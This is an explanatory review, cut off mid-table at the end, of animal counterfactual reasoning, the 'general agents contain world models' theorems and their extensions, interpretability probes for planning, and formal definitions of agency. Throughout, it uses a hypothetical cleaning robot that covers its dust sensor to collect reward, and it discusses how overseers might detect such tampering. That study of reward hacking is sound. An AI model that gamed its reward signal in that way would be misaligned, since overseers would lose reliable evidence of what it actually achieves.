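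In *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, Steiner and Redish (2014) looked for something closer to regret. Four rats ran round a ring with four feeders, each with a different flavour of food. When a rat reached a feeder, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait, from 1 second to 30 or 45, and the rat could wait or move on. Each session lasted an hour, so waiting at one feeder left less time for the others. Each rat had a fairly stable threshold for each flavour, and usually waited if the delay was shorter and left if it was longer.

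Occasionally a rat skipped a short delay and then met a long one. Steiner and Redish compared this with two situations that should be disappointing but involve no mistake:

| Situation | Previous delay | What the rat did | Present delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible regret | Below threshold | Skipped it | Above threshold |
| Same offers, no mistake | Below threshold | Waited and ate | Above threshold |
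| Two bad offers | Above threshold | Skipped it | Above threshold |

After a mistake, the rats tended to stop and look back towards the feeder they had skipped, which they did not do in the other situations. Steiner and Redish recorded 951 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and 633 in the ventral striatum, two regions involved in evaluating outcomes. The activity at these moments resembled the pattern from arriving at the skipped feeder, but only weakly resembled the pattern from eating that feeder's food, so the signal mainly represented the missed choice.

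The rats also became more willing to accept the long delay, and when they did, they spent about 15 seconds eating instead of the usual 25. The evidence on waiting is weaker. The difference was clearest when they were compared with rats that had just eaten (P = 0.01), which may simply have been less hungry. It was less certain when they were compared with rats that had met two bad offers, and so had not just eaten either (P = 0.06).

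The looking back and the neural activity are harder to explain by hunger. They suggest that a rat remembers the option it declined, at least for a few seconds. But it doesn't have to work out what would have happened, because the tone indicated the delay and the feeder always delivered. A strict counterfactual is easy to answer when the environment signals the result of each action in advance.

### How people judge the effect of their own actions

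People often have to find out whether their actions make any difference. A simple measure compares how likely an outcome is with and without the action:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a light comes on after 80 per cent of presses and 20 per cent of pauses, ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. If it comes on 80 per cent of the time either way, ΔP is 0 and pressing has no effect. To calculate ΔP, a learner needs only two running averages, one for presses and one for pauses.

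Experiments on how people judge control support a version of this comparison. In Neuroscience News' *How Does the Brain Know Whether Our Actions Actually Make a Difference?*, Zachary Mainen and Romain Ligneul describe two learning processes that run in parallel. The "actor" predicts what will happen next from the situation and the person's action, while the "spectator" uses the situation alone. If the actor predicts better, the action probably matters. If the light follows 80 per cent of presses and 20 per cent of pauses, and the person presses half the time, the actor can be right 80 per cent of the time and the spectator only 50 per cent.

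In another set of experiments, people had to distinguish changes they had caused from changes that would have occurred anyway. The model that best fitted their choices inferred the result of the forgone action from the result of the chosen one, by assuming the two would differ. This shortcut answers a strict counterfactual with little computation. It gives the right answer for machine B in the earlier example, where the two buttons always pay differently on the same toss, but the wrong answer for machine A, where they always pay the same. People who use it will tend to overestimate their influence when their actions make no difference.

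When people in experiments see the reward of the option they rejected, they learn more from results that favour their choice than from results that favour the rejected option.

More explicit decisions also draw on causal knowledge. In four experiments, Hagmayer and Sloman found that people based their choices on the causal structure of a situation, not just on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes, and treated those choices as interventions. In the hospital example, such people would not take a drug merely because patients who take it survive more often, but would ask whether the drug caused the difference.

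The beginnings of this ability appear early. Infants of two or three months kick more when their kicks move a mobile above the cot. *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026) simulated a learner that looks for the cause of the movement. The learner reproduced infants' behaviour, including the burst of extra kicking when the mobile stops responding, which it uses to test whether its kicks still work. Rival models failed in some conditions. These results support the causal account, but a simulation that matches infants' behaviour doesn't show that they have the same mechanism.

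### Do rats distinguish causing a tone from hearing one?

Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) claimed that rats make the same distinction between observing and intervening. They taught rats that a light was followed by a tone and, in separate trials, that the light was followed by food. If the light causes both, a tone suggests that the light has just been on and that food is likely. In the test, some rats simply heard the tone, while others had a new lever that produced it. The rats that simply heard the tone searched the food tray more than those that produced it themselves.

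In Pearl's notation, P(food | tone) is high in this arrangement, but P(food | do(tone)) is no higher than the chance of food without any tone. The rats had not produced the tone before the test, so they could not have learned from experience that producing it brought no food. If Blaisdell and colleagues were right, the rats used a causal model to make an interventional prediction about an action they had not tried.

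Dominic Dwyer, John Starns and Robert Honey (2009) proposed a simpler explanation. A rat can't press the lever and search the food tray at the same time, so rats that press will search less, whatever they believe about the tone.

Blaisdell's team ran controls that count against the simplest version of this explanation. Rats that had learned to associate a noise directly with food searched as much after producing the noise as after hearing it. The same was true of rats that had learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. If pressing simply got in the way of searching, it should have done so in both cases. An associative account can still work if competition affects weak expectations more than strong ones, since a tone that used to come after the light may be a poorer signal of food than one that used to come before it. Experimenters would have to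 measure that additional assumption separately.

Bowers and Timberlake (2018) made the comparison fairer by giving two rats in separate chambers the same stimulus at the same moments, followed by food at intervals. Both rats had a lever, but only one rat's lever could produce the stimulus, which then occurred in both chambers. The rats' experience of the stimulus therefore differed only in who caused it. The dispute over the 2006 experiment remains open, so that experiment is weak support for the claim that rats use causal models to choose actions they have never tried.

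### Ravens that choose a tool for later

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) tested whether ravens plan. Many ravens and crows hide food for later, but Lund University explains that this may be an instinct that applies only to food, so the experimenters used tools and bartering instead. The ravens learned to use a stone to get a reward from a box, and to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for a reward. Later, when they could not use either object immediately, they chose between a useful object and three useless ones. They could use their choice after 15 minutes, or after 17 hours in one experiment. They chose the useful object much more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance, and usually preferred it to a small piece of food they could eat at once. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly, as great apes do.

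Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a learner without any ability to simulate the future reproduces the main results. It stores a value v for each behaviour towards each stimulus, and a value w for each stimulus. After behaviour B towards stimulus S leads to stimulus S′, it makes two updates:

v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + α[ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

w(S) ← w(S) + α[ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

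Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a stone or a person. The value w lets a stimulus that leads to food, such as the sound of a dog trainer's clicker, become rewarding in its own right, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*. The learner chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to eᵛ, so behaviours with a higher v are more likely.

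Lind's settings make it possible to work through the bottle-cap case. The learning rate is 0.2, the good food is worth 6, and every v starts at 1. The ravens had at least 35 rewarded exchanges in training. Each exchange raises the value of the person who gives food, and this in turn raises the value of taking the cap. After 35 exchanges, v for taking the cap is about 5.98. Lind assumed five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects, which reduce their v to about 0.33. Ignoring a small cost for acting, the learner then picks the cap over three useless objects with probability

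e^5.98 / (e^5.98 + 3e^0.33) ≈ 0.99

With only eight training trials, as for the stone, the same calculation gives 0.85. Without w, the cap's v falls towards zero, because taking the cap is never followed directly by food, and the learner picks it only about 19 per cent of the time. The long delay hardly matters, because the learner has to remember only the learned values, not a plan, and animals retain such values for a long time. The apparent self-control also comes from these values, because Lind set the value of the small piece of food at 2, far below the learned value of the cap.

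Lind simulated 500 animals through the full sequence of training and tests. The simulated scores were close to the ravens' scores for the caps but underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone. The model also reproduced the lower scores of bonobos and orangutans in an earlier study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006), which had less training and no unrewarded trials with the useless objects.

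The model fit worst on a test in which apes received a reward for bringing back the right tool without having to use it. Two apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Mulcahy and Call thought the low score supported planning, because apes that had only learned to associate the tool with a reward should have done as well in this test as in the others. Lind replied that the longer gap between picking up the tool and getting the reward would make the association harder to learn.

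In reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn tendency. Lind's learner meets this definition without being able to imagine an outcome, so the definition doesn't distinguish imagining outcomes from associative learning. Lind concludes only that associative learning could account for the results, not that it does. A simpler mechanism isn't automatically the right one, and deciding between the two requires experiments for which they predict different results.

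A devaluation test would help show whether ravens represent the food they will get. After training ravens to exchange caps for one food and stones for another, experimenters could feed them one of the foods until they no longer wanted it, and then offer both objects without further rewards. Lind's learner would choose as before, because v and w don't record which food each object leads to. A raven that represented the food would choose the object that had earned the food it still wanted.

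Associative learning can't explain everything that some animals do. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues taught monkeys an ordered list of items in which the correct choice was always the item nearer the front. The researchers varied the amount of reward so that following the list conflicted with choosing the item that had brought the most reward. Model-free algorithms can't reach high accuracy under these conditions even after long training, but the monkeys learned to choose correctly. They must have stored something about the order of the list in addition to the value of each item.

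### Dennett's ladder

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett classified creatures by how they test possible actions. *Darwinian* creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour works badly. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. *Popperian* creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions in an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad action without suffering its consequences. *Gregorian* creatures also use tools from their culture, such as language.

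A cleaning robot that people programmed to cover its sensor resembles a Darwinian creature, if designers keep the programs that score well. The robot with the table is Skinnerian, and the robot with the sensor model is Popperian. The benefit of the inner test is most obvious when a mistake is dangerous. Suppose that, of ten untried actions, one is fatal and only one is good. A Skinnerian creature that tries them in random order until it finds the good one has a 50 per cent chance of dying first. A Popperian creature with an accurate model would take the good one immediately. With a wrong model it could choose the fatal action immediately, so the benefit depends on how well the model predicts the results of actions the creature has never tried.

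Most of the animal experiments don't place a species on a single rung. A rat that responds to devaluation after 100 presses but ignores it after 500 behaves like a creature on one rung early in training and on another later. The successor representation and Lind's learner also fall between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures, since they learn values or expected visits in advance but don't try out sequences of actions. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* similarly describes human counterfactual reasoning as a combination of several older processes, including learning what actions lead to and evaluating rewards that did not arrive.

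### How small can the nervous system be?

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* lists rodents, primates and some birds as animals whose actions respond to changes in both the causal relation between action and outcome and the value of the outcome. Dennett expected inner testing to be much more widespread, and thought that many invertebrates do some of it.

Insects pass tests that resemble devaluation. Makoto Mizunami and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty crickets to associate an odour with water, then let them drink as much as they wanted. After drinking, crickets that had received only a little training no longer responded to the odour, but those with extended training still did, much as Adams's rats kept pressing. However, the crickets had received water during training whatever they did, so the experiment tested whether their response depended on the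 present value of water, not whether they had beliefs about what an action causes.

Fruit fly larvae have even smaller brains, with about 3,000 neurons. Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel (2006) trained larvae to associate an odour with sugar. The larvae later moved towards the odour on a plate without sugar, but showed no preference for it on a plate with as much sugar as in training. Their learned behaviour therefore depended on whether there was anything to gain. A world model would produce this result, but so would a much simpler mechanism in which the taste of enough sugar suppresses the search for more.

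## When competent behaviour requires a model of the world

Fruit fly larvae can manage with very little because they face the same few tasks all their lives. An agent that does many different tasks may need more. Several theorems address how much more, using an agent's performance to derive what it must have learned.

### Good regulators and robots without models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

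Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that minimises entropy must follow a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call this policy a model because it assigns an action to every state.

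This makes some sense for a thermostat, whose heater is on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. But a constant policy also qualifies. If the cleaning robot covers its sensor in every round, the sensor never registers dust, so the entropy of the reading is 0. If the robot cleans instead, the sensor registers dust in a fifth of rounds, and the entropy is about 0.72 bits. Covering the sensor therefore regulates the reading better, and that policy counts as a model of the room even though the robot does the same thing whatever state the room is in.

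Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from repeated cycles of perceiving and acting, without an internal representation. A robot that can see dust can move towards the nearest patch and look again, without predicting where the dust will be. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks. Their theorem is about what the policies of such agents must contain.

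### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem is about an agent that accepts goals and acts in a Markov decision process without a reward. The process has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other.

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the history and a goal, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

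The agent may make mistakes. Its *failure rate* δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best agent achieves the goal)

If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this bound for every goal up to depth n, that its policy is deterministic and that it sees the full state.

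Suppose we want to know the probability that cleaning a dusty floor leaves it clean, but can only give the robot goals and watch what it does. We let it turn left or right as well as clean, and give it this goal:

- Turn left, then clean a dusty floor ten times and succeed at most k times, or
- turn right, then clean a dusty floor ten times and succeed more than k times.

The robot has to commit with its first move. It can't influence how many of the ten cleanings succeed, so it does best to pick the more likely result. If each cleaning works with probability 0.8, the probability of at most seven successes is 0.32 and of at most eight is 0.62. The best agent therefore turns right when k = 7 and left when k = 8. Dividing the value of k at which it starts turning left by the number of attempts gives 8/10 = 0.8, so we can work out a probability from the robot's choices even though it never states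 one.

A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two results are similarly likely. With δ = 0.5, it could still turn right at k = 8, because the probability of more than eight successes is 0.38, over half the 0.62 probability of eight or fewer. It could not do so at k = 9, where the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.89, so the estimate would be 0.8 or 0.9.

By repeating this for every state s, action and next state s′, we recover a whole world model. Richens and colleagues prove that each estimated probability P̂ is close to the true probability P:

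|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The depth matters because m attempts need a goal of depth 2m + 1, one step for the turn and two for each attempt. For P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 51, and at most 0.1 for an agent with δ = 0.9 on goals of depth 501. So even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one must encode an accurate model, if it can do this on long enough goals.

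The number of goals is manageable. For the robot with ten states and two actions, we need to estimate 200 probabilities. At depth 51, we can halve the range of k each time and find each switch with at most five goals, so 1,000 goals are enough.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. If a draught blows a cloth over the sensor in one round out of a hundred, the robot can meet the theorem's standard without having learned that this ever happens. The bound is 0 when P is 0 or 1, so the probabilities of impossible and certain events are recovered exactly.

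### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the bound gives no information, which could mean either that such agents need no model or that the proof fails to find it. Richens and colleagues settle this by proving that, even if an agent is optimal for all goals it must achieve at the next step, its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

To achieve such a goal, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. Any set of choices is therefore compatible with any value of a given probability between 0 and 1.

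An optimal myopic agent's choices show how its actions rank, but not how likely each action is to achieve the goal. If the robot covers its sensor when its goal is a dust-free reading, covering must be at least as likely as cleaning to produce one. The two probabilities could be 1 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1, and the robot could make the same choice. Such an agent may have a world model, but it doesn't need one.

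### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and then gave them goals that compare a run of successes with a run of failures.

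The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

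Deeper goals eventually stopped reducing the error, probably because the agents' own knowledge of the environment was limited. With 100 state-action pairs, 10,000 steps allow about 100 trials of each pair. A learner that estimates a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained.

The agents in this experiment were model-based. They learned transition probabilities and planned with them. The method had no access to those probabilities, and the experiment therefore shows that it can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. The experiment doesn't test whether a model-free agent acquires a model, so the case for that claim depends on the proof.

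### New environments instead of new goals

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), covers an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes. The agent knows what has changed and must choose a good policy for the new conditions.

Suppose an agent uses a car's warning light to decide whether to call a mechanic. Faults make the light come on. If somebody wires the light permanently on, it no longer indicates a fault, so the agent should decide based on how common faults are. If instead the light caused faults, wiring it on would cause them too, and the agent should call the mechanic every time. An agent that has learned only how often lights and faults occur together can't tell which response is right.

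Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's optimal policies under a large set of such changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its payoff. To recover them, a tester combines different changes in varying proportions and again finds where the agent's best decision switches. If the policies are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

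The theorem applies only if the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Calling a mechanic doesn't change whether the car had a fault when the light came on, so that example meets the condition. The cleaning robot example does not, because the robot's actions change the dust.

An agent needs more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they generally do not determine which variables within a single state cause which others. A robot that handles every new goal in its own room might therefore respond wrongly when a visitor hangs a coat over its sensor, if it could not learn from experience whether cloth affects the sensor's reading or is only associated with it.

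### What the 2026 theorems weaken

Later work relaxes different assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) keeps the method of either-or goals but allows random policies, hidden states and simpler goals. Nayebi assumes a limit on the average failure rate instead of on every failure rate. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that don't know which of several environments they are in.

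| Work | What the agent no longer needs | What the result requires instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cifuentes, random policies | A deterministic policy | A failure rate below 1/2 |
| Cifuentes, hidden states | A view of the true state | Goals about true states, with no time limit |
| Cifuentes, simpler goals | Competence at goals with many alternatives | A failure rate below 1/2 at goals with two alternatives |
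| Nayebi | Competence at every tested goal | A low average failure rate on informative tests |
| Yamin and colleagues | Knowledge of which environment it is in | Near-optimal behaviour in every environment |

The limit is 1/2 because an agent can choose at random. In the either-or goal, exactly one of the two results will occur, so a robot that turns left or right at random and then does the cleaning succeeds half the time. This is at least half as often as the best agent, but nothing about the world can be learned from its choices. Below this limit, the model can still be recovered from random policies, but the error bound is larger. At depth 51, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

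Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 25 attempts, the original either-or goal covers all of the roughly 34 million possible sequences of successes and failures. A simpler goal covers only two, such as "succeed seven times in a row" or "fail once". If cleaning works with probability 0.8, the probability of seven successes in a row is 0.21, of eight is 0.17, and of a single failure is 0.2. An optimal agent therefore prefers the successes to the failure when it needs seven, but not when it needs eight. These two choices alone show that the probability of cleaning working is between about 0.797 and 0.812. An agent can therefore be far less general than the original theorem assumes and still encode a model.

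#### Doing well on average

The original theorem does not cover agents that do well on most goals and fail completely on some, as in the 20-state experiment. Nayebi covers them by treating each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that bets on the less likely side a tenth of the time wins with probability 0.74, so its failure rate is 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075. An agent with a low failure rate must therefore rarely bet on the less likely side, unless the two probabilities are nearly equal. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always bets on the less likely side has a failure rate of only about 0.04.

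Under the weaker assumption, which limits only the average failure rate, deeper goals can't compensate for frequent failure, although they can when the limit applies to every goal. This is because one part of Nayebi's bound on the average error shrinks as goals get deeper, but another part always exceeds the average failure rate.

#### Hidden states

Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even if the agent can see nothing. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually have cleaned a dusty floor ten times, without knowing it, so its first turn is the only decision that requires knowledge. Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and expects that a penalty for slowness might overturn it. He also notes that if the goals were about what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its world.

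Nayebi uses goals about observations. A test consists of a series of actions and a possible result, such as "clean twice, and the sensor then registers no dust". The agent bets on whether the result will occur. Such a bet reveals only whether the probability is above a half, so the tester cannot distinguish 0.6 from 0.8. To find the probability, the tester lets the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances run from 0.05 to 0.95, an agent that always picks the better option reveals each probability to within 0.05. The tester recovers predictions of observations, which may not determine the hidden states behind them.

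#### Memory

Hidden states also make memory necessary. The cleaning robot's sensor reads no dust after the robot covers it with a cloth and after most cleanings. Suppose the robot must then bet on whether the sensor would register dust without the cloth. It certainly would after covering, and it would with probability 0.2 after cleaning. A robot that faces both cases equally often and can't remember which action it took does best by always betting on dust, which still gives an average failure rate of 0.375. A lower failure rate therefore implies that the robot's memory distinguishes the two histories. Nayebi proves a general version of this result.

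The same reasoning implies that if conditions change over time and the right bet changes with them, the agent must keep track of the conditions in memory. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to the role emotions play in behaviour, without claiming that the agent feels anything. The reasoning also implies that two agents that do well on the same tests, and store no more than they need, must draw the same distinctions between histories. It does not require an agent to remember a difference that no test depends on.

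Yamin and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that move between environments. For example, a robot in two office buildings with identical corridors might have to turn left for the charger in one and right in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the turning must differ between the buildings. Remembering the colour of the front door would be enough, so this result alone does not imply that the robot has a model of the world.

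To conclude that an agent has a world model, Yamin and colleagues add the condition that its memory contains enough information to estimate the value of certain probe goals. One can then decode approximately what each action leads to. The condition is close to the conclusion, because the value of a probe goal is a prediction about the next state. Yamin and colleagues also report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended Richens and Everitt's causal theorem to sequential decisions where actions affect the environment, which would make it cover agents like the cleaning robot.

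### From a world model to an agent that seeks reward

These theorems are not enough to show that capable agents optimise reward. The argument for that claim has three steps, each of which needs more than the theorems provide: a capable agent must have a world model, the model must let it predict the reward of every action, including actions it has never tried, and the agent must then take the best one.

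The theorems assume an agent that does well at many goals, while a reward-learning agent may have only one goal. The best policy for a single reward can be very simple. For example, over a long horizon, the robot's best policy is to fetch the cloth from the cupboard and then do nothing. That policy contains no transition probabilities, so a long horizon alone does not make a world model necessary.

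The proofs also depend on the agent's first move after it receives a goal. A learner with a table of action values could eventually do as well as a planner by practising each new goal for hundreds of rounds, but it would never meet the theorem's standard because it chooses badly at the start.

Agents that follow instructions fit the theorem better. Richens and colleagues designed their class of goals to include instruction following, and a language model that carries out varied tasks on request resembles a goal-conditioned policy. But the theorem doesn't establish whether any such system meets its standard of competence in an environment as open as the real world. Richens and colleagues argue that training one that does would be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that environment, and may be infeasible where the environment's behaviour is too unpredictable to learn.

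An agent that meets the standard might still not use a world model to choose its actions. Suppose an engineer with a perfect world model works out the best first move for each of the 1,000 goals above, along with the moves that follow, and stores them all in a robot. We could recover the engineer's model from the robot's choices, but the robot only looks up its moves, and it would have none stored for a goal the engineer left out. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

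The model also covers only what the theorist included in the state. If the state is just the dust on the floor, the robot can meet every requirement without any information about its sensor. If the state also includes the sensor, the cloth and a counter that records the reward, the model must predict that covering the sensor raises the counter. But the theorem then applies only if the agent is good at goals such as "raise the counter while the floor is dirty". Developers can therefore test whether an agent has learned how its reward works by testing which of these tasks it can do.

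If an agent passes such tests on a wide range of goals, the theorem gives strong reason to think that its policy contains the information needed to predict the results of tampering. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help overseers, because the model they could extract becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when reward hacking is a serious concern. An overseer could use the model to check what a plan would lead to before the agent carries it out. The theorem doesn't show whether the agent would choose to tamper, because it assumes that the agent's goals are given from outside.

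### Planning in a network trained without a model

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside the agent. They typically train a simple program, called a probe, to read a feature of the world, such as the position of pieces on a board, from the internal activity of the agent's network. They then alter that activity so that it represents something else, and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed to match.

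Work of this kind has found signs of planning in networks that weren't designed to plan. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, and Richens and colleagues cite it as evidence that model-free agents may learn to plan. "Model-free" describes how the designers set up the learner, so training could still produce a planner inside the network.

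Examining a network's internals can show whether it plans when its behaviour does not settle the question. The recurrent network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained on the two-step task made the same choices as a planner, but a fixed rule would also have produced them. Researchers could tell the two apart by finding and altering an internal representation of future steps, which a fixed rule does not have.

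Richens and colleagues raise two problems with using probes to look for a world model in a network. First, a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may be unclear whether the network contains the model or the probe has built it. Second, expecting the network to behave sensibly after its representation is changed is already close to assuming that it has a causal model. Their own method avoids probes, but it can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

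Knowing that a network plans internally also doesn't settle whether it is planning for a clean floor or a dust-free reading. A researcher could test this by looking for the activity that represents an uncovered sensor, changing it to represent a covered one, and seeing whether the robot stops reaching for the cloth.

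## What a system needs in order to count as an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever chooses the actions. All the cleaning robots are agents in this sense, including the one that designers programmed to cover its sensor, so calling a robot an agent does not tell us what it can predict or what it pursues. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed narrower definitions. A system with a fixed list of responses meets some of these, while others require learning, a causal model, or a body that keeps itself alive.

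*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of degrees of agency in AI to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. In 1995 they described a weak notion of agency, in which an agent works autonomously, interacts with other agents, perceives and responds to its environment, and takes the initiative. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief and intention. They noted that nobody had found a definition that everyone accepted.

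### Agents as systems that goals predict well

Dennett's definition depends on how people can predict a system's behaviour, not on what is inside the system. People can predict how a stone will fall by using the laws of physics, a method he calls the *physical stance*. To predict what a person will do, they usually ask what the person wants and believes, and expect the person to act accordingly. He calls this the *intentional stance*, and thinks people are justified in taking it towards anything whose behaviour it helps them predict.

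Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. An observer has a list of *devices*, which are rules from inputs to outputs, and a list of *agents*, each of which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. If the observer starts with even odds between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability that the agents on the list would behave as observed, and D is the same average for the devices.

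The test uses a triangle that moves through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
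|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the distant balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule.

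The result also depends on the observer. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who allowed for changes of goal concluded that the triangle was an agent, but one who assumed a single goal would have found that the device explained the path better.

An agent in this sense can be entirely reactive. Orseau and colleagues' example is the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go program, which plays well even without searching through future moves. A list of its weights would be very long, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are equally simple.

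### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. The score measures how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. They compare it with a family of imaginary mice that value getting the cheese at 1 and missing it at −1, and that move towards it with probability

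P_β = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

When β is 0 the imaginary mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always moves towards the cheese. The best match has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8. The score is the average gain in log probability over a random guess:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions. If the mouse's movements had no effect on whether it got the cheese, its score would be 0.

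A high score doesn't show which goal a system has. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from where the cheese is. For the same reason, a cleaning robot that covers its sensor in every round scores 0.69 both for reward and for the cleanliness of the floor. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance at a goal. The cleaning robot would then score −0.69 for cleanliness, but the robot programmed to cover its sensor would still have the same scores as the robots that learned to do so.

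A goal-directedness score also depends on which outcome is measured. Any policy that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Measuring it towards the effects of that text would be more useful, but a low score might only mean that the researchers measured the wrong effect.

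### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a plumber who knew about the wider pipe would choose a bigger rock.

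Their main example is again a mouse. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. At the start p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, so the expected reward for choosing right is

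pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30. The experimenter then changes p, q or both, and lets the mouse learn about the change:

| Ends up where it intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Reward for left | Reward for right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
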